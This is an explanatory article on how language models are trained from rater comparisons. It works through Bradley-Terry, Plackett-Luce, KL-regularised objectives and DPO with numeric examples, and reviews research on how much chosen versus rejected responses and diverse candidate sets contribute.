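# Learning from comparisons among several responses in language model training

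## What raters compare and how a model learns from it

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Answering a person well is a different task from continuing a web page, so they then train it further on judgements of its responses. Usually a rater sees two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the best one or ranks them. The rater may be a user, a paid annotator or another model.

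*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" to illustrate how much people's preferences can differ. Suppose a model produces four responses. Response A offers comfort that draws on the reader's faith, B is a secular reminder that healing takes time, C suggests a bereavement group, and D is one line of condolence. These four responses are the candidate set, and the number of candidates, K, is 4. A religious rater reads them and clicks on A.

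That click ranks A above B, C and D, but doesn't rank those three against each other. It shows only that this rater preferred A to the other responses on the screen, not that A is good. Researchers call A the "chosen" response and the others "rejected", though D may be a decent message to a grieving stranger.

### From choices to scores

When a rater picks response A over B, C and D, the simplest way to use that choice is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of a response that developers provide as an example. SFT would make A more likely without using B, C and D, so the information in the rater's comparison would be lost.

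To use the rejected responses, developers need an assumption about how choices come about. The common one is that every response has a hidden score, called its reward, and that a higher reward makes a win more likely without guaranteeing it. The Bradley-Terry model puts this into a formula:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. If responses A, B, C and D have rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, then A beats B with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%, and beats D with probability $\sigma(3)$, about 95%.

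Nobody observes these rewards, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 10 to all four rewards above would leave every probability the same, because only the differences matter. A reward of 2 therefore means nothing by itself. The textbook recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons it was not trained on, and by the behaviour it leads to.

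With more than two candidates, the Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea. The probability that a rater picks response $y_i$ as the best of K is

$$P(y_i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

where the sum runs over all K candidates. In the example A wins with probability 64%, B with 24%, C with 9% and D with 3%. A full ranking works like a series of such picks. The rater takes the best, removes it, takes the best of what remains, and so on, and the probability of the ranking is the product:

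$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "ranks above", and each response is numbered by its place in the ranking. The order A, B, C, D has probability 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.73, or about 31%. With K = 2, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

All of this assumes, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) states, that each prompt and response has one underlying human-preference reward, which is fixed but unknown. This assumption fits the grief example poorly. If half the raters are devout and always pick A, while the other half are secular and always pick B, the best-fitting rewards for A and B are equal, just as they would be if every rater had tossed a coin.

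### From scores to a trained model

The model in training is called the policy, written $\pi$. It is a probability distribution over responses, so $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. Training starts from a fixed copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it stood after SFT. The standard objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

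averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy. The second is a penalty for drift. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid, and it rewards entropy, which means spreading probability over many responses. In the experiments on writing style, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because raters judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

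The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, takes the reference probability of each response and multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$. Then it divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Pretend that A, B, C and D are the only possible responses and that the reference model produces them 10%, 40%, 30% and 20% of the time. With the rewards from before, the optimal policies are:

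| Response | Reward | Reference | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (faith) | 2 | 10% | 13.5% | 33.6% | 62.5% | 99.98% |
| B (secular) | 1 | 40% | 44.4% | 49.4% | 33.8% | 0.02% |
| C (group) | 0 | 30% | 27.2% | 13.6% | 3.4% | under 0.01% |
| D (one line) | −1 | 20% | 14.9% | 3.3% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

At β = 1 the secular response is still the most common, despite its lower reward, because the reference model strongly favoured it. At β = 0.1 the policy gives A almost every time, even though the rewards are the same in every column. This severe loss of variety in a model's outputs is called mode collapse.

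A real model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute $Z(x)$. The older route to the solution is therefore reinforcement learning: the policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy a little, over and over. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both the reward model and the sampling. They solved the equation above for the reward:

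$$r(x,y) = \beta \, \big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

The awkward term $\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains, with each difference of logarithms written as the logarithm of a ratio, is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly, known as direct preference optimization (DPO):

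$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The penalty on drift has not gone away. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, it now enters through the reference model inside the loss.

Suppose A is chosen, D is rejected and β = 0.5. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. If a few steps of training double A from 10% to 20% and halve D from 20% to 10%, the expression in the large brackets becomes 0.5 × (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.693, its logistic value is two thirds, and the loss falls to 0.405. The pair's weight also falls, from one half to one third, because DPO weights each pair by how far the policy still is from ordering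 it correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. If training on many comparisons brings the policy to the β = 0.5 column of the table, the bracket for A and D equals 3, the gap between their rewards. DPO and the longer route have the same optimum if Bradley-Terry holds and the data are plentiful.

### How the practice developed

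Showing people several responses predates all of these methods. In *Deep Active Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Asghar, Poupart and colleagues (2016) built a small chatbot that offered its user five replies at every turn. A search procedure penalized words already used in the other replies, to keep the list from filling up with variants of "I don't know". The user typed one character to pick a reply, or wrote a better one, and the system trained only on that reply, with the ordinary SFT loss. They chose K = 5 because a smaller set usually left out a good reply and a larger one was tiresome to read.

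With a high enough learning rate, the chatbot could learn from a single correction. After a user typed "Good idea, may I join you?" in reply to a remark about lying in bed with pizza, the chatbot ranked that reply first the next time a similar remark came up. Higher rates also made it forget what it had learned before. One person trained the chatbot on 200 prompts, and five judges compared it with versions without this training. It did 14 to 21% better on three of four qualities, but the test prompts were rewordings of training prompts, so the result mostly shows that the chatbot retained what it was taught.

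*The RLLChatbot* (Gontier, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used both chosen and rejected replies as training data. At each turn, paid workers picked one reply from a list drawn from nine separate generators. The picked reply counted as an up-vote and the others as down-votes, which gave 10,292 positive and 60,469 negative examples. These examples trained only a scorer that chose among the replies, and the generators stayed the same. The best scorer ranked the worker's choice first 39% of the time, compared with 29% for the system that had entered a competition the year before.

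Treating every unchosen reply as a negative example overstates the workers' judgment. They had to pick a reply even when all of them were incoherent, so the least bad one became a positive example, and a close second-best got the same zero as nonsense. Bradley-Terry-style models avoid this because they use only the fact that one response was preferred to another. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI took this approach in 2019. They had people choose the best of four texts and fitted a reward model with the Plackett-Luce formula for a single choice. Their early experiments had shown that people struggle to give consistent absolute scores. Choices were also noisy, and the researchers agreed with one another on only about 60% of four-way comparisons, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

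InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, made the method widely known. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank between four and nine responses per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. They split each ranking into all its pairs, six for K = 4 and 36 for K = 9, and trained a reward model on these with the Bradley-Terry loss. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in as many as eight pairs and the pairs from one ranking were closely related. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one training step solved the problem and reduced computation. They then trained the language model against the reward model, using PPO with a KL penalty. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of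 the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

DPO has since made the reinforcement learning step optional. The Japanese developers of LLM-jp-4 went straight from SFT to DPO, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). Pairs are still the usual training data, even where richer judgements exist. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, note that many academic studies score several responses with a reward model and then keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

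Comparisons also no longer require a human rater. The DPO dataset for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 260,000 pairs. A language model judged half of them, according to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026). In the other half, the chosen response comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, so the label depends on which model wrote the text.

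### Two kinds of diversity

Candidate diversity is how much the responses shown to a rater differ. Output diversity is how much the trained model's responses vary when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. One does not necessarily lead to the other.

Before any training, a prompt can make the candidate responses more varied without changing the model's everyday answers, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four responses both by independent random sampling, the usual method, and by asking a model in a single prompt for four responses that represent diverse values. On average across models, 15% of the randomly sampled sets had at least one response that leaned toward traditional values, compared with 60% of the sets generated from the single prompt.

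Training can also turn varied candidates into uniform outputs. The 2016 chatbot generated five deliberately different replies, and training then made the user's pick its most likely answer. In the grief example, the four candidates are about as different as such responses get, yet at β = 0.1 the policy still ends up with one of them. Varied candidates help the model learn which kind of response raters prefer, but how often it still produces the other kinds depends on β and the rest of the training set-up.

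### What a developer has to decide

Someone has to choose the candidates before raters compare them, and raters can't pick a response that was left out. The reference model also matters. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with reward, so a response whose probability starts near zero becomes common only if its reward is very large.

More candidate responses give more comparisons, but the rater has to read every response. Picking the best of four settles three of the six pairs, while ranking all four settles all six but takes longer. If the rater only picks the best, the developer can treat the pick as one choice among four, break it into pairs for DPO, or keep only the chosen response for SFT.

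The choice of β also affects how much the model's responses vary. With β = 0.1, a secular user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" gets an appeal to faith almost every time. With β = 1, the same user gets response B about half the time, but so does the religious rater who chose A.

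## What is lost by training only on the preferred response

Suppose a user asks a model to summarize a news article, and the model writes three kinds of summary. Type A is short and accurate. Type B is accurate but rambling. Type C includes a fact that the article doesn't contain. Raters prefer A, accept B and dislike C. Before training, the model writes A 10% of the time, and B and C 45% each.

In this example, each type has its own adjustable score, called a logit. Logits turn into probabilities just as rewards do in the Plackett-Luce formula for a single pick. SFT on a type A summary changes the logits in the direction that raises log p(A) fastest, where p(A) is the probability of A. In that direction, the logit of A rises by 0.90, one minus its current probability, and the logits of B and C each fall by 0.45, their current probability.

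DPO, with A chosen and C rejected, works on the difference log p(A) − log p(C). The logit of A rises by 1, the logit of C falls by 1, and the logit of B stays where it is. Leaving out β and the weight that DPO gives each pair, and taking steps of unit size, makes the two methods easier to compare:

| | A (short, accurate) | B (rambling) | C (invented fact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 45% | 45% |
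| SFT on A, one step | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| SFT on A, two steps | 55% | 22% | 22% |
| A over C, one step | 31% | 51% | 19% |
| A over C, two steps | 59% | 36% | 5% |

A gains almost as much from SFT as from the comparison, but SFT doesn't distinguish B from C, because an example of a good summary contains no information about which of the alternatives is worse. After two steps, the SFT model still invents a fact in 22% of its summaries, compared with 5% for the model trained on the comparison.

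The benefit depends on which response the rater rejected. If the pair had been A over B, the same calculation would give 51% for the invented facts after one step. If the rater picks A from all three and the developer turns that choice into two pairs, "A over B" and "A over C", training lowers B and C together, and one step leaves each type at about a third, close to the result of SFT. Separating B from C requires a full ranking or a direct comparison of the two.

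A real model builds all its responses from the same tokens and weights instead of having a separate logit for each one, so lowering the probability of C can also lower the probability of A, sometimes with damaging results. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether rejected responses help in practice.

### What wrong answers add

In the early 2020s, some researchers found reinforcement learning important, while others found that SFT on the preferred responses was enough. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, sorted the methods by two properties. A method has what they called a negative gradient if it lowers the probability of some responses, and it uses on-policy sampling if it trains on fresh responses from the model being trained. SFT on preferred responses has neither property, DPO has a negative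 gradient, and PPO has both. PPO's negative gradient comes from comparing each reward with an average and lowering the probability of responses that fall below it.

Methods with at least one of the properties generally did better, and having both helped further. The size of the benefit depended on how often the reference model already produced the best responses. SFT could work well when these responses were common, but it was slow to shift probability toward them when they were rare, as type A is in the example. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to SFT's objective, which favors spreading probability over every good response in the data, while the other methods' objectives let them concentrate on a few good responses and move probability to those quickly.

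Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, isolated the effect of training on wrong answers more cleanly. They trained two separate add-ons to Mistral-7B, a small open model: a positive one to give high probability to correct answers, and a negative one to give high probability to wrong answers. For each option in a multiple-choice question, the combined system subtracts the negative add-on's log-probability from the positive one's, then picks the option with the highest result.

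On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, the untrained model scored 60.0%. Training on 6,615 questions with their correct answers raised the score to 66.3%. The negative add-on, trained on the same questions with a wrong option each, raised it to 81.2%. Most of the gain came early, when going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points, while each doubling of the correct answers added less than one. The system did about as well when Hamdan and Yuret left out the correct answers and used the untrained model as the positive side. Similar jumps appeared with two other models and on a second benchmark, HellaSwag.

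A few hundred wrong answers can't contain much science. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge and learned from the wrong answers how to use it. But the people who write exam questions may give their wrong options a typical length or phrasing, and a model could learn to spot these quirks without knowing any science. This could also explain a sudden jump after a hundred examples. HellaSwag is even more vulnerable to this problem, because a language model wrote its wrong endings and people wrote the right ones.

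Two of their variations help separate the explanations. In the first, the negative add-on learned from wrong options that belonged to other ARC questions. These have the same quirks but helped less than wrong options from the same question, so the connection between question and answer must matter. In the second, the wrong answers came from HellaSwag, so that "Which substance is a compound?" was paired with "is playing the piano". This add-on could not learn ARC's quirks, yet accuracy still reached 70%. Perhaps subtracting any second model's log-probability cancels a general bias toward answers that are common phrases. Quirks and real discrimination may both contribute to the remaining gain of about 11 points, from 70% to 81%. Training an add-on on the wrong answers without their questions would show how much the quirks alone can raise accuracy, but Hamdan and Yuret did not try it.

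Picking an option is also easier than writing an answer, and generating text with a system that has two add-ons is awkward. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested generation directly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, attempted each of 7,500 problems eight times per round, and a program checked the final answers. One copy of the model was trained only to raise the probability of its correct solutions, and another only to lower the probability of its incorrect ones.

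They measured pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. (This k counts attempts at test time and has nothing to do with the size of a candidate set.) The results on the MATH benchmark and on AIME 2025, a harder competition, were:

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
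| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, the copy that was never rewarded for correct solutions did slightly better on a single attempt than the copy trained only on correct solutions. The gap was wider with many attempts, because training only on correct solutions made the model repeat itself and fail some problems it could solve before.

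The mathematics of the update explains both effects. Raising the probability of a sampled response lowers all the others, including good ones that the model happened not to produce. Lowering a sampled response raises all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. In the summary example, a unit step that only lowers log p(C) gives A 10%, B 66% and C 24%. The invented facts become rarer, but B gains most of the probability that C loses because B was already common. The results of training only on mistakes therefore depend on what the model already tends to do. This suited Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which before training got at least one of 256 attempts right on 96.9% of the MATH problems.

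Zhu and colleagues also note that these updates are small for tokens the model is nearly certain of, such as routine grammar, even when those tokens occur in a wrong solution. They add that the updates for a mistake stop once the model no longer makes it, whereas training on correct solutions keeps pushing the probability of those solutions toward 100%.

The contrast was sharper in a second model, Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without long reasoning. With long reasoning, it solves 94.5% of MATH problems on the first attempt. The group trained it with long reasoning switched off. Penalizing mistakes raised its score in that mode to 94.0%, but rewarding correct solutions brought no improvement, probably because it reinforced the style of answer that already dominated.

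In these experiments, a rejected response is wrong, and a program can check that. Rejected responses in preference data are not always wrong. In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) argues, without new experiments, that errors are easier to specify than preferences. But a rater can reject a response that contains no error, as when a religious rater passes over a secular message of condolence.

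### The case for the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had undergone SFT but no preference training. For each of 41,633 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, they took five responses by other models and ranked them with a reward model. They then trained with DPO on different pairings of these responses.

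The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, on which a language model judges the trained model's answers against a baseline model's, with a correction for length. The starting model scored 12.7. When the rejected response was always the worst, improving the chosen response from the second-lowest grade to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best, changing the rejected one from the second-best to the worst raised the score only from 33.6 to 36.5. The pattern was the same with a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, where the score rose from 15.2 to 20.9 as the chosen response improved and stayed between 19.2 and 20.9 as the rejected one changed.

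Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues ran another experiment to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen response added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly the same, while widening the gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen response stayed the same.

Three theorems support these results. The first, on coverage, is that a DPO step leaves a response's probability unchanged if that response never appears in the data, either as chosen or as rejected. A developer who never shows raters an excellent response therefore can't expect DPO to find one. The proof assumes that each response's score can move independently of the others. In the summary example, B is missing from the pair and its logit does not change, but its probability still rises from 45% to 51% because C falls.

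Real models depart from the theorem much further, because a change to one response carries over to similar ones. In a small experiment, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading, unlike any response in the data. The model had learned from the difference between the two answers that more headings are better, and nothing in the pairs indicated where to stop. When both answers had three headings, DPO hardly changed the average.

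The second theorem describes where DPO ends up. Let $\pi_w(y|x)$ be the share of chosen responses to prompt $x$ that are $y$, and $\pi_l(y|x)$ the share of rejected ones. If chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently of each other, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

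where $Z(x)$ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. This holds even if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't. Two sets of rejected responses that differ only in places where chosen responses are rare can lead to much the same policy, and that is the theoretical reason for giving rejected responses less attention. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the policy becomes $\pi_w$, an exact imitation of the chosen responses.

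Pan and colleagues infer that the chosen responses set an upper limit on quality. This is true in that special case when β = 1, but by their own formula, a model trained with a lower β can do better than the average response it trained on. Suppose 70% of the chosen summaries are type A, 25% are B and 5% are C, and the rejected ones come from the reference model. At β = 1, the trained model writes A 70% of the time. At β = 0.5, the formula squares each ratio, and the share of A becomes 97%. Developers commonly use values between 0.03 and 0.1, which concentrate the model's output much more. A still has to appear among the chosen responses for this to work.

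The third theorem shows when DPO turns into SFT. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed in advance and the rejected ones are whatever the model currently writes. The gradient of the DPO loss, which indicates how to change the model's weights, is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}\Big(w \, \big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w|x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l|x)\big)\Big)$$

where $w$ is the weight that DPO gives the pair. When β is small, $w$ stays close to one half for every pair. The rejected part is then half the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y|x)$ over the model's own responses, and that average is always zero, because probabilities must add up to 1 and can't all fall at once. The summary example shows the cancellation. Lowering A moves its logit by −0.90 in 10% of the draws, and lowering B or C moves the logit of A by +0.10 in the other 90%, for a total of zero. What remains is

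$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2} \, \mathbb{E}\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w|x)\big) + \frac{\beta^2}{4} \nabla \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

which is SFT on the chosen responses plus a small penalty for drifting from the reference model.

The terms cancel because the rejected responses are an unjudged random sample of what the model writes, including good summaries. If a rater selectively rejects type C, the terms no longer cancel. The theorem therefore applies when a developer pairs expert answers with whatever the model produces, but it does not show that a rater's rejections are worthless.

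Pan and colleagues tested the prediction with the best responses from UltraFeedback. Their results can be set beside those for ordinary DPO on the same chosen responses, with the worst responses rejected:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on the best responses | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
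| DPO, best over the model's own | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

The second and third rows are nearly the same, as the theorem predicts. On AlpacaEval 2, SFT alone gains 23.1 points, compared with 24.9 for DPO with the model's own responses.

The last row is less favourable to SFT. SFT on the best responses slightly lowered the model's scores on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. DPO with the worst responses rejected raised each score by about three points. It also did five points better than SFT on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Rejected responses seem to matter little for the kind of quality that AlpacaEval 2 measures, but more for accuracy and following instructions.

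### Where the chosen responses come from

The two bodies of evidence may conflict less than they appear to. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, the chosen responses came from outside the model, and the best of them were much better than what the starting model could write, so copying them teaches it something new. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the model had only its own solutions, and raising the probability of what it already does can teach it less. Imitation may therefore be enough when the chosen responses come from a stronger source, while rejected responses may matter more when all the candidates are the model's own. This explanation is an inference that none of these groups proposes, but other experiments bear on it.

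Geng and colleagues provide the most direct test. They removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B or better, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the rest, so that even the chosen responses were worse than what the model itself would write. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. In a second experiment, the chosen responses were the model's own and the rejected ones came from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. SFT lowered the average to 62.7, DPO raised it to 64.3, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. DPO's gains are small, but in both experiments SFT lowered the average and DPO raised it, as the inference predicts.

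Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to the training recipe of Tülu 3, an open model. The original recipe takes chosen responses from a pool that includes models of around 70 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as the judge. They instead used a 3-billion-parameter model for every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for every rejected one, with no judge. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks. They found that once the chosen responses were not much worse than the starting model's own, the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered most.

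That contradicts Pan and colleagues, who trained the same starting model and found that the gap hardly mattered. Two likely reasons for the disagreement are the source of the chosen responses and the choice of benchmark. Pan and colleagues relied mainly on AlpacaEval 2, where imitating a stronger model directly raises the score. Geng and colleagues also included tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding in their average.

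In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 19,000 long solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, all with wrong final answers. It scored 41.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 10.0% for the ordinary instruction-following version of the same model and 52.8% for a copy trained on correct solutions to the same problems. A model can learn a great deal by imitating even the failures of a much stronger model, because a long wrong solution still contains many sound steps and attempts to check them.

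In one experiment, a model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 wrote 32 solutions to each of 2,069 problems. SFT on its own correct solutions lowered its average over four benchmarks from 66.1 to 64.6. All five methods that also used the 14,896 wrong solutions beat SFT, with averages from 65.8 to 68.5. The best method penalized the sound steps inside wrong solutions less. DPO was the weakest of the five, and its 65.8 was slightly below the starting model's average, so training on rejected responses doesn't always improve a model.

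The SFT result should be interpreted with some caution. The whole drop came from AIME 2024, where the score fell from 70.6 to 62.9, while scores on the other three benchmarks rose slightly. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen many of the training problems with better solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and that it now replaced those solutions with its own poorer ones.

A model can learn from its own responses. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its own correct solutions raised its score on MATH from 63.2% to 74.1%. A program had sorted the correct solutions from the incorrect ones, and a model trained on the correct solutions learns from that sorting even if it never sees the incorrect ones. In the summary example, SFT triples the share of type A regardless of where the summary came from.

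Recent work casts doubt on the other half of the inference, that rejected responses matter little when a stronger source supplies the chosen ones. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. They trained each model with SFT on about 76,000 correct programs by GPT-4o, then with DPO on about 24,000 new problems, again using GPT-4o's programs as the chosen responses. Only the source of the rejected programs varied, and every rejected program had failed at least one test.

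Common practice is to use the model's own failed programs as the rejected responses. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this gave a success rate of 59.7%. Replacing them with the failures of a 1-billion-parameter model raised it to 63.3%, and mixtures of the two fell in between. At every model size, failures from each smaller model tested gave better results than the model's own. Changing only the rejected responses made a difference of 3.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only the chosen response matters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a project on choosing which responses to compare, reached a compatible conclusion with general prompts: good chosen responses are not enough if the rejected ones are also strong, because the two then differ too little.

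The order of training may explain the remaining disagreement. The models that Cai and colleagues trained had already imitated GPT-4o before DPO began, so they had less to gain from further imitation. The model that Pan and colleagues used had not been trained on its chosen responses before. If so, imitation produces most of the improvement early on, and rejected responses matter more once the model has learned what it can from the source of the chosen responses. This is also an inference, and the type of task could instead explain the disagreement. Much of the evidence for rejected responses comes from mathematics, science questions and code, where a rejected answer is wrong, while the evidence against comes mostly from open-ended conversation, where a rejected answer may only be less pleasing. An experiment could test the two explanations by varying the source of the chosen responses and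 the type of task separately, with both SFT and DPO.

### Which wrong answers teach the most

Some kinds of rejected response may be more useful than others. An old idea in machine learning favours near misses, examples that are wrong in only one respect. Hamdan and Yuret found support for this idea. Their negative add-on improved most when trained on wrong options for the same question, less with wrong options for other questions, and least with unrelated text. It also became good at distinguishing plausible wrong answers from right ones, an ability that training on correct answers alone barely improved.

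Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, built a model only to produce near misses. They trained it by reinforcement learning with part of the usual reward reversed, so that a solution scored highest when its final answer was wrong and its reasoning looked sound. A separate reward model, trained to recognize good mathematics, scored one of these solutions at 3.34, the correct solution at 3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution at −3.13. They then ran DPO on three models that had already been through reinforcement learning, using each model's own correct solutions as the chosen responses.

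The average score over seven benchmarks fell by 0.5 to 3.9 points for all three models when the rejected responses were ordinary wrong solutions, and rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points when they were convincing ones. That gain is smaller than the 2.03% improvement in the paper's abstract would lead a reader to expect, and small for the work of training an extra model to write convincing wrong solutions. The losses may be more useful for a developer to know about, since collecting ordinary wrong solutions is easy and common.

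Cai and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. After SFT on GPT-4o's programs, a model's own failures are near misses, and these were the least useful rejected responses. Among several failed programs drawn from one source, the ones to which the model being trained assigned lower probability worked better. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, the less likely failures led to a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for the more likely ones.

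Training against a near miss can cause problems. Suppose a task calls for the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number gets the essential point wrong, and the model learns that point from the comparison with a correct program. A program that returns the largest number, but never anything below zero, gets only a detail wrong. Lowering its probability also works against the part it shares with the correct program.

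This may explain why near misses worked so well for Hamdan and Yuret. Their two add-ons had separate weights, so training the negative one to recognize plausible wrong answers could not change what the positive one had learned about right answers. DPO makes both changes to the same weights.

A rejected response can also be too far from a real answer to help much. Cai and colleagues paired failed programs with the wrong problems and, separately, shuffled programs' tokens into random order. In both cases the model still learned more than it did from gibberish of the same length, which added little to the gains from further training on the chosen programs alone. Part of the benefit of a rejected program therefore comes from its being recognizable as code, rather than from its particular mistake.

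## Producing candidates that differ in ways raters care about

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four separate times. All four replies opened with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. A rater choosing among them can only go by small differences in wording, so the developer learns almost nothing about what that person wants from a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues also asked the model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values. One treated procrastination as a sign that the user needed a break, one offered to talk through the task, one suggested starting with just five minutes of work, and one said that life isn't all about productivity. The developer can learn more about a rater from a choice among these replies.

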